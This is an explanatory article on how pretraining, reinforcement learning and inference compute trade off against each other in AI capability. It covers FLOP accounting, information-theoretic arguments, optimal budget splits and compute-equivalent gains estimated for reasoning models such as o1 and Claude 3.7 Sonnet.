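# Exchange rates between pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference compute in comparisons of AI capability

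## Three ways to spend compute, and what an exchange rate between them means

Compute is the arithmetic that chips carry out to train and run an AI model. Researchers count it in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication. The developer of a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, can use compute in three main ways. Pretraining teaches the model to predict text. Reinforcement learning (RL) then trains it on tasks where software can score its attempts. After training, the developer can use inference compute to let the model work longer on each problem.

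The same increase in compute improves capability by different amounts depending on which of these uses it goes to. An exchange rate between two uses is the number of orders of magnitude (factors of ten) by which compute for one must grow to give the same improvement as one order of magnitude more for the other. These rates matter most when comparing companies or countries. Outsiders can often estimate how many times more chips one has than another, but that ratio alone is not enough to determine how much better its models will be.

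### What happens in each stage

A language model is a large formula with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. It takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During pretraining, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token in a passage, and the training software then adjusts the parameters slightly to make the actual next token more probable. This happens trillions of times. The Chinese developer DeepSeek pretrained V3, a model it released in December 2024, on 14.8 trillion tokens.

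Reinforcement learning (RL) needs no text to imitate. *What went into training DeepSeek R1*, from the research group Epoch AI, describes the loop that turned V3 into a reasoning model. The model writes several attempts at each question in a batch. A verifier scores every attempt, for instance by running unit tests on a program or checking the final answer to a maths problem. For each question, the software subtracts the average score from each attempt's score and divides by the spread of the scores. It then adjusts the model's parameters to make above-average attempts more likely and below-average ones less likely, and repeats the process with a new batch. If every attempt at a question fails, the scores are all equal and the model learns nothing from that question, which is one reason RL works much better on a strong pretrained model.

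The model's parameters stay fixed during inference. The model reads a question and writes its reply one token at a time. It often writes a long reasoning trace first, which is intermediate text in which it works towards an answer. Using more inference compute means generating a longer trace, or making several attempts from which a person or a program picks the best.

A developer pays for pretraining and RL once per model, but pays for inference at every use. Epoch AI describes the one-time cost of training as part of a "train-once-deploy-many" property. A leading model may train on tens of thousands of chips, while each running copy needs only a few dozen. Toby Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, stresses the recurring cost of inference. If a capability depends on reasoning traces 30 times as long, the developer pays 30 times as much for every answer, and having more customers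 doesn't spread that cost. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* accepts this but replies that the cost of reaching any given level of capability falls fast. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, put the median fall at 73 times a year on one index of benchmarks, with wide variation between levels. The burden is therefore heaviest for capabilities that models have only just reached.

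### Counting the operations

The usual rules for counting compute come from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020). When a model processes a token, each parameter is used in roughly one multiplication and one addition, so the forward pass uses about 2 FLOP per parameter. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how each parameter contributed to the error and uses about twice as much compute as the forward pass. Pretraining therefore uses about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, while inference, which needs only the forward pass, uses about 2. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024) adds pretraining and inference compute to get a model's lifetime total.

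Many current models are mixtures of experts, which send each token through only some of their parameters. Only these active parameters count toward the compute estimate, as *Hugging Carbon* (2026) explains. DeepSeek V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion per token, so its pretraining on 14.8 trillion tokens took 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

RL uses compute for both inference and training. Generating an attempt takes 2 FLOP per parameter per token, and training on it takes another 6, so *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (2026) counts 8 in total. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) counts 10, because many RL methods also run each attempt through a frozen earlier copy of the model to keep the new one from drifting too far from it. If a second model scores the attempts,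 its operations count too, and *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) includes a separate term for them.

Eight is a rule of thumb, and the actual split between generation and learning can be very different. In the training runs that *Divergent Paths* (2026) examined, generation took 89 per cent of the FLOP and learning took 11 per cent. The training method discarded every group of attempts that all received the same score, so the model generated a lot of text that it never learned from.

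In a hypothetical example, a developer pretrains a model with 10 billion parameters, all of them active, on 1 trillion tokens. After that, the developer runs RL on 50,000 questions, with 16 attempts at each and 5,000 tokens per attempt. Users then receive answers of 5,000 tokens each, including reasoning.

| Use | Tokens | FLOP per parameter per token | Total FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 1 trillion | 6 | 6 × 10²² |
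| RL | 4 billion | 8 | 3.2 × 10²⁰ |
| One answer | 5,000 | 2 | 10¹⁴ |

RL uses about half a per cent as much compute as pretraining here. One answer uses almost none, but 600 million answers use as much as the pretraining run. A service that gives 10 million answers a day reaches that total in two months, or in two days if the reasoning is 30 times as long.

These rules ignore most of the compute used by attention, the mechanism by which a model relates each token to the earlier ones. That compute grows with the length of the text. According to Epoch AI, attention uses as much compute as the parameters at around 50,000 tokens for Meta's Llama 3 70B, but at only about 5,000 for DeepSeek V3. Long reasoning traces can therefore take much more than 2 FLOP per parameter per token.

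Jobs that use equal FLOP can also take different amounts of time on a chip. Epoch AI estimates that V3's pretraining achieved about 23 per cent of its chips' peak speed. This share, called utilisation, can differ from stage to stage. Generating text also depends heavily on memory and on the links between chips. That may be why Epoch AI's *AI scaling* lists separate growth rates in November 2026 for the capacity to run AI agents (4.6 times in a year) and for compute capacity (2.6 times).

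### Slopes on a logarithmic axis

Kaplan and colleagues found that a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, falls as a power law in compute with an exponent of about 0.05. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89. Another tenfold increase multiplies the loss by 0.89 again but requires ten times as many additional FLOP. Because the improvement depends on the factor by which compute grows, researchers plot capability against the logarithm of compute, which gives every tenfold increase the same width.

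Scores on benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions) often climb in a roughly straight line on such an axis. They cannot do so for ever, since a score has a floor and a ceiling, and the straight stretch is the middle of an S-curve. For RL, Shen and colleagues use a form from earlier work:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^γ)

Here R is the score after RL compute C, R₀ the score before any RL, A the ceiling, C_mid the compute at which the score is halfway from R₀ to A, and γ the steepness. If p is the fraction of the gain from R₀ to A already achieved, the slope per order of magnitude of compute is proportional to p(1 − p). This product is 0.25 at the halfway point and 0.09 when p is 0.1 or 0.9, so the curve is about a third as steep there. The same training method can therefore look productive or nearly useless depending on which part of the curve is measured. Shen and colleagues saw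 this in small language models they trained to play chess. Their larger models showed low slopes on the easiest puzzles because they were already close to the ceiling.

An exchange rate is the ratio of two slopes. If a score rises by *a* points for each order of magnitude of one kind of compute and by *b* points for each order of magnitude of another, then one order of magnitude of the first raises the score as much as *a*/*b* orders of magnitude of the second. Ord derives such a rate from two charts OpenAI published for o1, its first reasoning model. A hundredfold increase in inference raised o1's score on a mathematics competition from roughly 20 to 80 per cent, or 30 points per order of magnitude. A hundredfold increase in RL raised it from about 33 to 66 per cent, or a little over 16 points per order of magnitude. So it takes nearly two orders of magnitude of RL to match one of inference.

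The other way to measure a rate is to hold the score fixed. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* defines the rate as a local elasticity, which is the fall in inference compute divided by the small rise in training compute that allows it, both in orders of magnitude, with performance unchanged. If 10 times more pretraining helps as much as 30 times more inference, one order of magnitude of pretraining is worth about 1.5 of inference, because 30 is about 10^1.5. If it helped only as much as 10 times more inference, the rate would be 1.

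Most published rules of thumb fall in or near that range of 1 to 1.5. Epoch AI rounds to 1 for simplicity. Ord assumes 1.5, while his earlier Forethought essay, *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, equates one order of magnitude of inference with between half and one order of magnitude of pretraining, which is a rate between 1 and 2. The agreement counts for less because these estimates share sources. Both of Ord's figures rest on Jones (2021) and Villalobos and Atkinson (2023), and Epoch AI's rests on the second of these.

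The choice of units can distort an exchange rate, and the error is easy to miss. Ruiloba Portilla compared models trained with about 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP and found that the smaller ones needed 1.6 million tokens to reach a score on science questions that the larger ones reached with 111,300. He gives the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, but the token counts differ by a factor of 14, which is nearer 1.2. Tokens also aren't equal amounts of compute. A model with ten times the training compute usually has more parameters, so it uses more compute per token. If it had three times as many active parameters, the smaller model would need less than five times the inference FLOP, and the rate would drop to about 0.7 orders of magnitude of inference compute per order of magnitude of training compute.

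No single exchange rate applies in all cases. Epoch AI expects the trade between training and inference compute to work over a few orders of magnitude at most, after which more of one no longer makes up for less of the other. The stages also affect one another. In the chess experiments, the slope of the RL curve grew with the number of pretraining tokens, so a developer that pretrains on fewer tokens also gets less from each tenfold increase in RL compute.

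### The margin and the total

An exchange rate describes the improvement from the next tenfold increase in compute. The total gain from a stage is a different quantity. Researchers often express it as a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which pretraining compute would have had to grow to achieve the same improvement. A stage can have a large total gain even if a further tenfold increase in its compute would add little.

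RL seems to have been such a case, and the logarithm explains why it looked so efficient in its first years. If a stage gains *s* points per order of magnitude and the developer has already used *C* FLOP on it, one more FLOP adds about *s*/(2.3*C*) points. If RL has half the slope of pretraining but has received a hundredth of the compute, the next FLOP adds 50 times as many points in RL. In the worked example above, a tenfold increase in RL raises total training compute by about 5 per cent. Once RL has grown as large as pretraining, the same tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5, from 2 units to 11.

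Ord holds that RL scales badly, while Epoch AI, writing with staff of Google DeepMind's policy newsletter, holds that reasoning training yields far more per FLOP than further pretraining. Both can be right about the same model, because Ord counts the gain per order of magnitude of compute and Epoch AI counts it per FLOP. Epoch AI's example is the step from OpenAI's GPT-4o to o1, which raised the score on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, from 48 to 77 per cent. They think this step probably took less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pretraining compute. This example overstates the gain from RL, though, because o1 also uses much longer reasoning than GPT-4o. When Ord compared two Anthropic models, one with reasoning training and one without, most of the improvement came from reasoning traces about 30 times as long, and only a small part remained at equal length.

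Developers saw early on that the cheap gains from RL were temporary. In January 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote that "Spending $1M instead of $0.1M is enough to get huge gains" and that companies were racing to spend hundreds of millions. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale*, which quotes him, concluded that RL compute could grow tenfold every few months only while it was a small part of the total. Its growth would then have to slow to that of training compute as a whole, which was about fourfold a year at the time. Bob McGrew, formerly head of research at OpenAI, made the same point about pretraining. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes him as saying that it was "just waiting for reasoning to catch up to log-linear returns".

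### What a compute ratio leaves open

Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Comparisons between the United States and China are also stated as ratios. What does such a ratio imply about capability when the two sides divide their compute differently among pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference?

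In a simple example, a leader has 90 units of compute and a follower has 10. The leader puts 30 units into each of pretraining, RL and inference, while the follower puts 8 into pretraining and 1 into each of the others. The leader's compute advantage is a factor of 9 overall, but under 4 in pretraining and 30 in RL and inference. Compared with an even split, the follower has gained 0.38 orders of magnitude of pretraining and given up 0.52 each of RL and inference. If an order of magnitude is worth the same in every stage, the follower has lost more than it gained. But if an order of magnitude of RL or inference is worth only a tenth as much as one of pretraining, the follower has come out ahead of an even split and is closer to the leader than the ratio of 9 suggests.

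Epoch AI finds that developers use most of their compute for experiments, which belong to none of the three uses, so a ratio of total compute can be far from the ratio for any finished model. Inference compute improves an answer only if it is used on that answer, and a developer has to share its chips among all its users. A leader with nine times the follower's inference chips and nine times its traffic therefore has no more compute per task.

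## What theory predicts: information per unit of compute and the best division of a budget

Some researchers have tried to predict how RL compares with pretraining by counting how much information each gives the model per FLOP. Others take the slopes as given and work out how a developer should divide a budget between the stages.

### Counting bits

Information is measured in bits. An outcome with probability p carries −log₂ p bits, so a fair coin toss carries 1 bit and a one-in-a-thousand event carries about 10. Ord applies this measure to training in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford AIGI, 2025).

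In pretraining, the model can learn from every token. Specifying one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 takes about 16 bits, which is the most an untrained model can learn from it. Once the model has learned how common each token is, the next one carries about 11 bits. A well-trained model can predict much of the text from context, and Ord estimates that it learns about 3 bits per token. As a check, he divides GPT-4's storage capacity, about 3 × 10¹³ bits by his estimate, by its roughly 10¹³ training tokens, and again gets 3 bits per token. This is weak support, because capacity is only an upper limit on what the model stored.

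RL with a pass-or-fail score gives the model one outcome per attempt, however long the attempt is. If the model succeeds with probability p, a pass carries −log₂ p bits and a fail carries −log₂(1 − p). Weighting each by how often it happens gives the average:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

H, the average information per attempt, peaks at 1 bit when p = 0.5, the only point where its derivative, log₂((1 − p)/p), is zero. It falls to 0.47 bits at a success rate of 10 or 90 per cent, and to 0.08 bits at 1 or 99 per cent. A pass on a task the model nearly always fails is very informative, but almost every attempt at such a task fails, and those failures provide little information. Ord points out that this also means reliability takes a lot of compute to achieve. To get from 90 to over 99 per cent, a model may have to practise tasks it already mostly passes.

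RL's disadvantage grows with the length of each attempt. DeepSeek's R1 used about 12,000 tokens per problem on a mathematics competition, so Ord takes 10,000 as a reasonable figure for early reasoning models. At that length, RL yields one bit per 10,000 tokens, which is 30,000 times less than pretraining's 3 bits per token. For tasks that take a person an hour or two, he guesses a million tokens per attempt, which raises the factor to about 3 million. He gives the overall range, in round numbers, as 1,000 to 1,000,000.

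*LoRA Without Regret*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, counts the attempts in DeepSeek's training of R1-Zero, a version of R1 that went straight from pretraining to RL. The RL run took 10,400 steps, with 32 questions per step and 16 attempts per question. That makes 5.3 million attempts and at most 5.3 million bits, which is less than a megabyte. At 3 bits per token, the pretraining of V3 supplied about 8 million times as many bits. If the attempts averaged 5,000 tokens, RL used about a four-hundredth as much compute as pretraining, so it supplied about 20,000 times fewer bits per FLOP.

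Even 5.3 million bits is an overestimate. Attempts that end in the same answer get the same score, so 16 attempts at a question can reveal only which of at most 16 answers is right, or that none is. With at most 17 possibilities, each question provides at most about 4 bits.

The count implies that a model that receives little information should need to change very little. Thinking Machines tested this with LoRA, a method that freezes a model and trains a small set of added parameters. In RL on maths problems with an 8-billion-parameter model, training the smallest set, of 3 million parameters, worked as well as training the whole model. In supervised training on larger datasets, small sets fell behind once they ran out of capacity.

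### Whether fewer bits make a flatter curve

Getting fewer bits per FLOP doesn't necessarily lower the slope of RL, or therefore change its exchange rate. Suppose that pretraining with compute C gives a capability of s log C, and that RL works the same way but gets k times fewer bits per FLOP. RL then gives s log(C/k), which equals s log C − s log k. Plotted against log C, the RL curve is shifted to the right by log k, but its slope is still s.

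A commenter raised this objection when Ord suggested that the shortage of bits explained the shallow RL slope he had read from OpenAI's charts. For RL to have a lower slope, its bits per FLOP must fall faster during training than those of pretraining. The commenter thought this might happen because harder tasks need longer attempts. A model can also overfit to its RL tasks, which makes later bits less relevant to the benchmark, although better and more varied tasks would reduce this. A rising success rate also lowers the bits per attempt, but pretraining has a similar problem as text becomes more predictable to the model.

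Ord agreed that his explanation was not quite the right shape, and worked out the effect of attempts getting longer during training. In DeepSeek's chart of R1-Zero's training, the average attempt grew roughly linearly, from 500 tokens to about 9,000 over 8,000 steps. If length is proportional to the number of steps so far, n steps take 1 + 2 + … + n units of compute, which grows as n². A hundred times the compute therefore allows only ten times the steps. If capability rises linearly with log n, RL's slope against log compute is half what it would be with attempts of constant length. More generally, if length grows as n^m, the slope falls by a factor of m + 1.

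Ord estimates that one order of magnitude of pretraining compute is worth three of RL, or in the commenter's terms that RL is "a power of 3 worse". By his estimate, two orders of magnitude of RL match one of inference, and 1.5 of inference match one of pretraining, so he multiplies 2 by 1.5 to get 3. Longer attempts explain only the factor of 2. They would explain the whole difference between RL and pretraining if inference and pretraining traded at 1 to 1, as Epoch AI assumes.

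The commenter guessed a power of 1.5 to 2, or lower if developers hold the length of attempts fixed. To match a hundredfold increase in pretraining, a developer would need to increase RL a millionfold at a power of 3, but a ten-thousandfold at 2 and a thousandfold at 1.5.

The square-root argument has its own weaknesses. R1-Zero's attempts started at 500 tokens, so for the first few hundred steps compute grew almost in proportion to steps, and the full halving applies only late in the run. Longer reasoning also tends to raise scores by itself, so some of the extra compute improved accuracy directly. Finally, Ord assumed that capability rises with the logarithm of the number of steps.

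### What a bit is worth

*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) accepts the bit count but disputes the conclusions drawn from it. Pretraining uses most of its bits to predict words that have no bearing on whether the model can do a given task, while a pass or fail result is entirely about the task. The essay adds that a bit count alone can't explain why RL can produce strong gains in as few as ten steps, or why RL works better than training a model to imitate its own successful attempts, even though imitation gives a signal at every token.

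In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) measured how small a useful change to a model can be. They trained only 13 numbers, or 26 bytes, in a version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with about 7 billion parameters. RL raised its score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from 76 to 91 per cent. Supervised fine-tuning of the same 13 numbers raised it to only 83 per cent.

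Some of that gain may come from the set-up, since the same paper lists 88 per cent for the untrained model under another training framework. The gains on harder tests are more convincing. The average score across six maths benchmarks rose from 40 to 50 per cent when 13 parameters were trained, and to 55 per cent when all of the model's parameters were. Thirteen parameters take up only 26 bytes, which can't hold much mathematics, so the skill must have been in the model already. Morris and colleagues note that Qwen may have seen similar problems in pretraining.

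A bit of information from RL can be far more useful than a bit from pretraining, but only if pretraining has already brought the model close to the task. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, proved a version of this for a simplified language model in which only the last layer learns. If the pretrained model gives the right answer with probability α, the number of attempts RL needs grows roughly as 1/α. If the model does little better than chance, that number can grow exponentially with the length of the answer. For example, an answer with six steps and ten options at each step has a million possibilities.

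With feedback at each step, the guesser needs at most ten tries per step, or 60 in all, and in Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu's proof the exponential growth becomes linear. The limit of one bit per attempt therefore comes from the pass-or-fail score. In an example from Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation*, a model learns from such a score that "21" is the wrong answer but not which step of its working was wrong. Developers can choose more informative feedback. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) proposes using the error messages and failed tests that many coding environments already produce.

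Partial scores can also provide more information. The number of tests a program passes out of ten has 11 possible values and can carry up to 3.5 bits. A score stored as a 32-bit number could in theory carry 32 bits, though Ord doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from it.

*An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (Patel, Confavreux and colleagues, 2026) studies a small mathematical model of a learner that makes a series of yes-or-no decisions. With lenient scoring, which rewards the learner for getting eight out of ten right instead of all ten, it improves 36 times as fast at the start. But later it improves much more slowly, because the reward increasingly goes to attempts that still contain mistakes.

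Ord attributes RL's success to concentrating its few bits of information on a narrow set of tasks. RL can take a model very far on those tasks, while pretraining also improves thousands of skills that nobody was targeting. If he is right, the exchange rate depends on the test. RL compute will look valuable on maths and coding benchmarks, which resemble its training tasks, and much less valuable on a broad sample of other work.

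### Dividing a budget between the stages

Suppose capability is a weighted sum of the logarithms of the compute in each stage:

K = a log P + b log R + c log I, with P + R + I = B

P, R and I are the compute for pretraining, RL and inference, and B is the whole budget. The weights a, b and c are the slopes. One more FLOP raises K by an amount proportional to a/P in pretraining and to b/R in RL, so if a/P is larger than b/R, the developer can raise K by moving compute from RL to pretraining. At the best division, no move between stages raises K, so a/P = b/R = c/I. The compute in each stage is then proportional to its weight, and pretraining gets a/(a + b + c) of the budget. A fixed number of answers that users want doesn't affect the split, because dividing I by a constant only subtracts a constant from K.

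The weights are slopes, so exchange rates are enough to calculate the shares. The table uses Ord's rate of one order of magnitude of pretraining compute to 1.5 of inference compute, and varies the rate for RL between his estimate and the commenter's.

| Orders of magnitude of RL worth one of pretraining | Pretraining | RL | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 17% | 33% |
| 2 | 46% | 23% | 31% |
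| 1.5 | 43% | 29% | 29% |

Even a rate of 3 gives RL a sixth of the budget. Small departures from the best split also require little extra compute. With the weights in the first row, a developer that divides its compute into equal thirds needs about 9 per cent more compute to match the best split, while one that gives RL half a per cent and divides the rest in the best proportion needs about 55 per cent more.

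The formula can't be right for a model with no RL, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, which would make the model infinitely bad. The formula also treats capability as one number to which every stage contributes. Another commenter on Ord's work objected that some skills come only from practice in RL environments. Even if giving RL 5 per cent were best for skills that both stages can teach, a developer might sensibly give it 70 per cent to teach the skills that only RL can.

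The formula also implies that the best shares stay the same however large the budget is. Shen and colleagues instead found in their chess models that RL should get a larger share as the budget grows. In the more detailed mathematical model of Patel and colleagues, RL's best share first rises with the budget and then falls, while pretraining gets the largest share.

The model by Patel and colleagues has supervised fine-tuning between pretraining and RL. Fine-tuning corrects every decision, though some corrections are wrong, while RL gives a reward only if every decision in an attempt is right. A learner that guesses six yes-or-no decisions gets a reward in one of 64 attempts on average, so RL alone makes almost no progress at first. Fine-tuning gets the learner past this stage, and RL is then useful because its rewards contain no errors. With still more compute, longer fine-tuning becomes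 useful again because it raises the level that RL eventually reaches. Patel and colleagues also saw the slow start in a language model with a billion parameters. But their theory uses single-layer networks and leaves out the cost of obtaining corrections, so developers can't rely on its predicted budget shares to decide what to spend.

### Training against inference

Epoch AI derives a rule for the two-way choice between training and inference. Suppose a developer can cut training compute by β orders of magnitude and make up for it with α more orders of magnitude of inference. Starting from training compute T and inference compute I, every division of the following form performs equally well, whatever the value of t:

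T × 10^(−βt) and I × 10^(αt)

If T and I are already the combination that uses the least compute, the total is at its minimum when t = 0. Setting its derivative to zero there gives αI = βT, so training should get α/(α + β) of the compute and inference β/(α + β). This is the weighted-logarithm result with two terms, since equal performance requires the weights of training and inference to be in the ratio α to β.

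In Epoch AI's example, increasing training compute by one order of magnitude makes up for reducing inference compute by two. A developer has 300 zettaFLOP (a zettaFLOP is 10²¹ FLOP) and at first splits it equally between training and inference. Raising training by 0.1 orders of magnitude and lowering inference by 0.2 leaves performance unchanged but reduces the total to about 283 zettaFLOP, with 189 for training and 94 for inference. This is almost exactly the two-to-one split that the rule recommends. If the developer instead starts with 200 for training and 100 for inference, the same change raises the total to 315, and the opposite change raises it to 317.

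By the usual rules of thumb, one order of magnitude of training compute can be traded for 1 to 1.5 orders of magnitude of inference compute, which implies that training should get 50 to 60 per cent of the budget. The rate would have to be above 10 or below 0.1 to justify giving one use ten times as much compute as the other, and Epoch AI finds no evidence for rates that extreme.

The rule requires only that the developer can trade training compute for inference compute near its current position, but it fails if the developer can't do so. Most of the techniques that Epoch AI lists can replace between one and two orders of magnitude of training compute. If a developer has already used them all to save on inference, inference may still dominate its costs, with no way to reduce it further by using more training compute.

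The developer also has to choose T before it knows how many answers users will want. Suppose that the rate is 1 and the developer plans for 100 units each of training and inference compute, but demand turns out to be ten times as high as expected. Inference then takes 1,000 units, for a total of 1,100. Had the developer known, it could have trained a better model with 316 units and met the same demand at the same quality with another 316, for a total of 632. If demand is instead a tenth of what it expected, the developer uses too much compute by the same proportion, this time on training.

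## Compute-equivalent gains estimated by comparing models

Outsiders can look up the benchmark scores of released models and can often estimate how much compute developers used to pretrain them. From these figures they can calculate the compute-equivalent gain of reasoning training, or of any other technique added after pretraining. This measures how much reasoning training is worth in practice, which counting bits can't show.

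### From a score to an amount of compute

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, set out the method. A model with pretraining compute C scores p on a benchmark, and the same model with the new technique scores p*. If a model without the technique would need pretraining compute C′ to score p*, the compute-equivalent gain is

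G = C′ / C

The definition assumes that the developer uses both amounts as well as possible, with the best balance between parameters and training data.

Developers rarely carry out the larger run just to find C′, so researchers estimate it from existing models. If a small model with the technique outscores a large one without it, the ratio of their training compute is a lower bound on G. If there are enough plain models in one family, researchers can instead fit a curve of score against pretraining compute. For a score between 0 and 1, a simple S-curve is

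ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + b log₁₀ C

Here a sets the position of the curve and b its steepness. The researchers find the point where the curve reaches p*, read off C′ and divide by C. If the plain model lies on the curve, the result is

log₁₀ G = [ln(p* / (1 − p*)) − ln(p / (1 − p))] / b

Suppose the plain models in a family score 30 per cent at 10²⁴ FLOP and 50 per cent at 10²⁵. Extending this trend gives 70 per cent at 10²⁶. If the reasoning version of the 10²⁵ model scores 70 per cent, its compute-equivalent gain is 10.

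Small errors in the curve have large effects on the estimated gain, because the logarithm of the gain is inversely proportional to the slope b. If the true curve is half as steep as the fitted one, the gain in this example is 100 instead of 10. Small differences in score also have large effects near the ceiling. A reasoning model that scores 93 per cent would have a gain of about 1,000, and one that scores 95 per cent would have a gain of about 3,000.

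### Cheap techniques with large gains

Davidson and colleagues calculated gains from results in other researchers' papers, without running their own experiments, and sorted the techniques into five types. Most of the gains were above 5 and many were above 20, while the one-time compute a technique required was typically less than 1 per cent of pretraining compute. The table gives one example of each type.

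| Type | Example | Gain | One-time cost, as a share of pretraining | Inference compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Fine-tuning a model to use a calculator, a search engine and other software | Over 20 on facts, arithmetic and dates | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Prompting | Asking for step-by-step reasoning | Over 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10 times |
| Scaffolding | A program that has the model search through many possible solutions | Over 10 on a coding test | None | 80 times |
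| Choosing between solutions | A verifier that picks the best of 100 attempts | Over 26 on school maths | 0.05% | 200 times |
| Data | Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific papers | About 5 on science, over 67 on hard maths | 10% | Unchanged |

The tool-using model in the first row is Toolformer, which has 6.7 billion parameters. On questions about facts, arithmetic and dates, it outscored OpenAI's GPT-3, which took about 20 times as much compute to train. Its translation scores did not improve significantly, even though it could use a translation system. The gain from tool use therefore ranged from 1 (no improvement) to over 20, depending on the task.

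To build the verifier, researchers generated 100 solutions to each of 7,500 maths problems with a 6-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, then trained a copy of the model to predict which solutions were right. On a new problem, the model generated 100 solutions and the verifier selected one. This combination outscored a 175-billion-parameter model that had taken 26 times as much compute to train. Some of the gain came from using more inference compute. Generating and checking 100 solutions takes about 200 times as much compute as generating one. The larger model uses about 26 times as much compute per token as the small one, so the small model with its verifier needed about 8 times as many FLOP per answer as the larger model.

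One of the largest gains in the survey came from an early use of RL. OpenAI made InstructGPT by fine-tuning GPT-3 on examples of people following instructions and then running RL against a model of human preferences. This training took about 0.3 per cent of the pretraining compute. The compute-equivalent gain was over 3,900 when measured by how often people preferred the model's answers, but there was no gain on many standard language benchmarks. Davidson and colleagues call the 3,900 figure overly optimistic because the RL had optimised for human preference.

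### The gain from reasoning models

In *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025), Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI applied the method to reasoning models. They fitted S-curves to the scores of OpenAI's GPT models and treated o1 as the reasoning version of GPT-4o. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, o1 at its highest reasoning setting scored what the curve predicts for a non-reasoning model with about 9 times GPT-4o's pretraining compute. They also tested other versions of o1, its successor o3 and two maths benchmarks, and found that early reasoning models had gains on the order of 10. They think these models probably took less than 20 per cent more training compute than the models without reasoning.

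Ho and Berg also compared two Anthropic models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The gains ranged from 1 to 100, with a central estimate of about 10. Claude 3.7 Sonnet can answer with or without "extended thinking", a long reasoning trace before the answer, so they could estimate its contribution separately. On a logarithmic scale, about half of the total gain came from the step from 3.5 to 3.7 without extended thinking, and the other half came from extended thinking. For a total gain of 10, each half is a factor of about 3. Ord attributes a larger share to longer thinking.

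Even without extended thinking, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as 3.5, so longer answers may also explain some of the half of the gain that Ho and Berg attribute to training. Extended thinking multiplied the number of tokens by a further 10 to 20. If that gave a gain of about 3, one order of magnitude of pretraining was worth between 2 and 2.6 orders of magnitude of inference. This is a worse rate for inference than the usual 1 to 1.5, but the range for the total gain, 1 to 100, is wide enough to be consistent with either rate.

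The gain also varied between benchmarks. With its largest thinking budget, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a gain four times as high on a mock mathematics competition as on GPQA Diamond. Ho and Berg then compared the average scores of reasoning and non-reasoning models across Epoch AI's collection of benchmarks. Reasoning models did essentially no better on about 10 per cent of the benchmarks, but scored more than 5 percentage points higher on most of the others. Reasoning helped little with writing fiction or guessing where a photograph was taken. It helped most on tasks with answers that software can check. But on a test of creative, open-ended answers, several reasoning models beat GPT-4.5, a non-reasoning model that probably had more training compute.

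### Evidence from 2026

Researchers have published little since then that could replace the figure of 10. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 review, lists only three estimates for post-training, those of Davidson and colleagues, Ho and Berg, and Anthropic. Anthropic's is an informal figure of 3 times a year, for which it gave no reasoning. Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, a list of the group's work up to September 2026, contains no new estimate of the gain from reasoning.

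The closest later evidence, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), concerns the speed of progress. It tested eight types of curve on four measures of AI capability over time. On three of them, separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. If the gap is widening, a gain measured on the first reasoning models is too low for recent ones.

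That study can't show how much of the faster trend comes from RL, because developers increased RL and inference compute over the same few months. The three measures are also weighted heavily towards maths and programming. The fourth measure, a set of coding tasks that allows five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration, though it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

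The early gain also came when RL used little compute, so it doesn't show how much the next tenfold increase would add. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), most language models had used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training until reasoning models appeared in late 2024. OpenAI then prioritized post-training for GPT-5 because additional compute brought larger gains there than in pretraining.

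### Sources of error

Ho and Berg call their estimates highly uncertain, partly because so few models were suitable. They had too few data points to fit curves for Qwen, DeepSeek or xAI's Grok, and no compute estimates for Google's Gemini. *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* (Denain, 2025) also leaves out o1 and many other top models because their compute was unknown.

It's also hard to know which pairs of models differ only in reasoning training. Anthropic described Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended thinking as an upgraded version of 3.5, and Ho and Berg took this to mean that it was 3.5 with reasoning training added. If Anthropic also improved the data, the estimated gain includes that improvement. OpenAI may have built o3 on GPT-4.1 instead of GPT-4o. The problem is worse for DeepSeek, which trained V3 partly on the outputs of an earlier version of R1. Comparing V3 with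 R1 would therefore understate the benefit of reasoning training, because V3 already had some of it.

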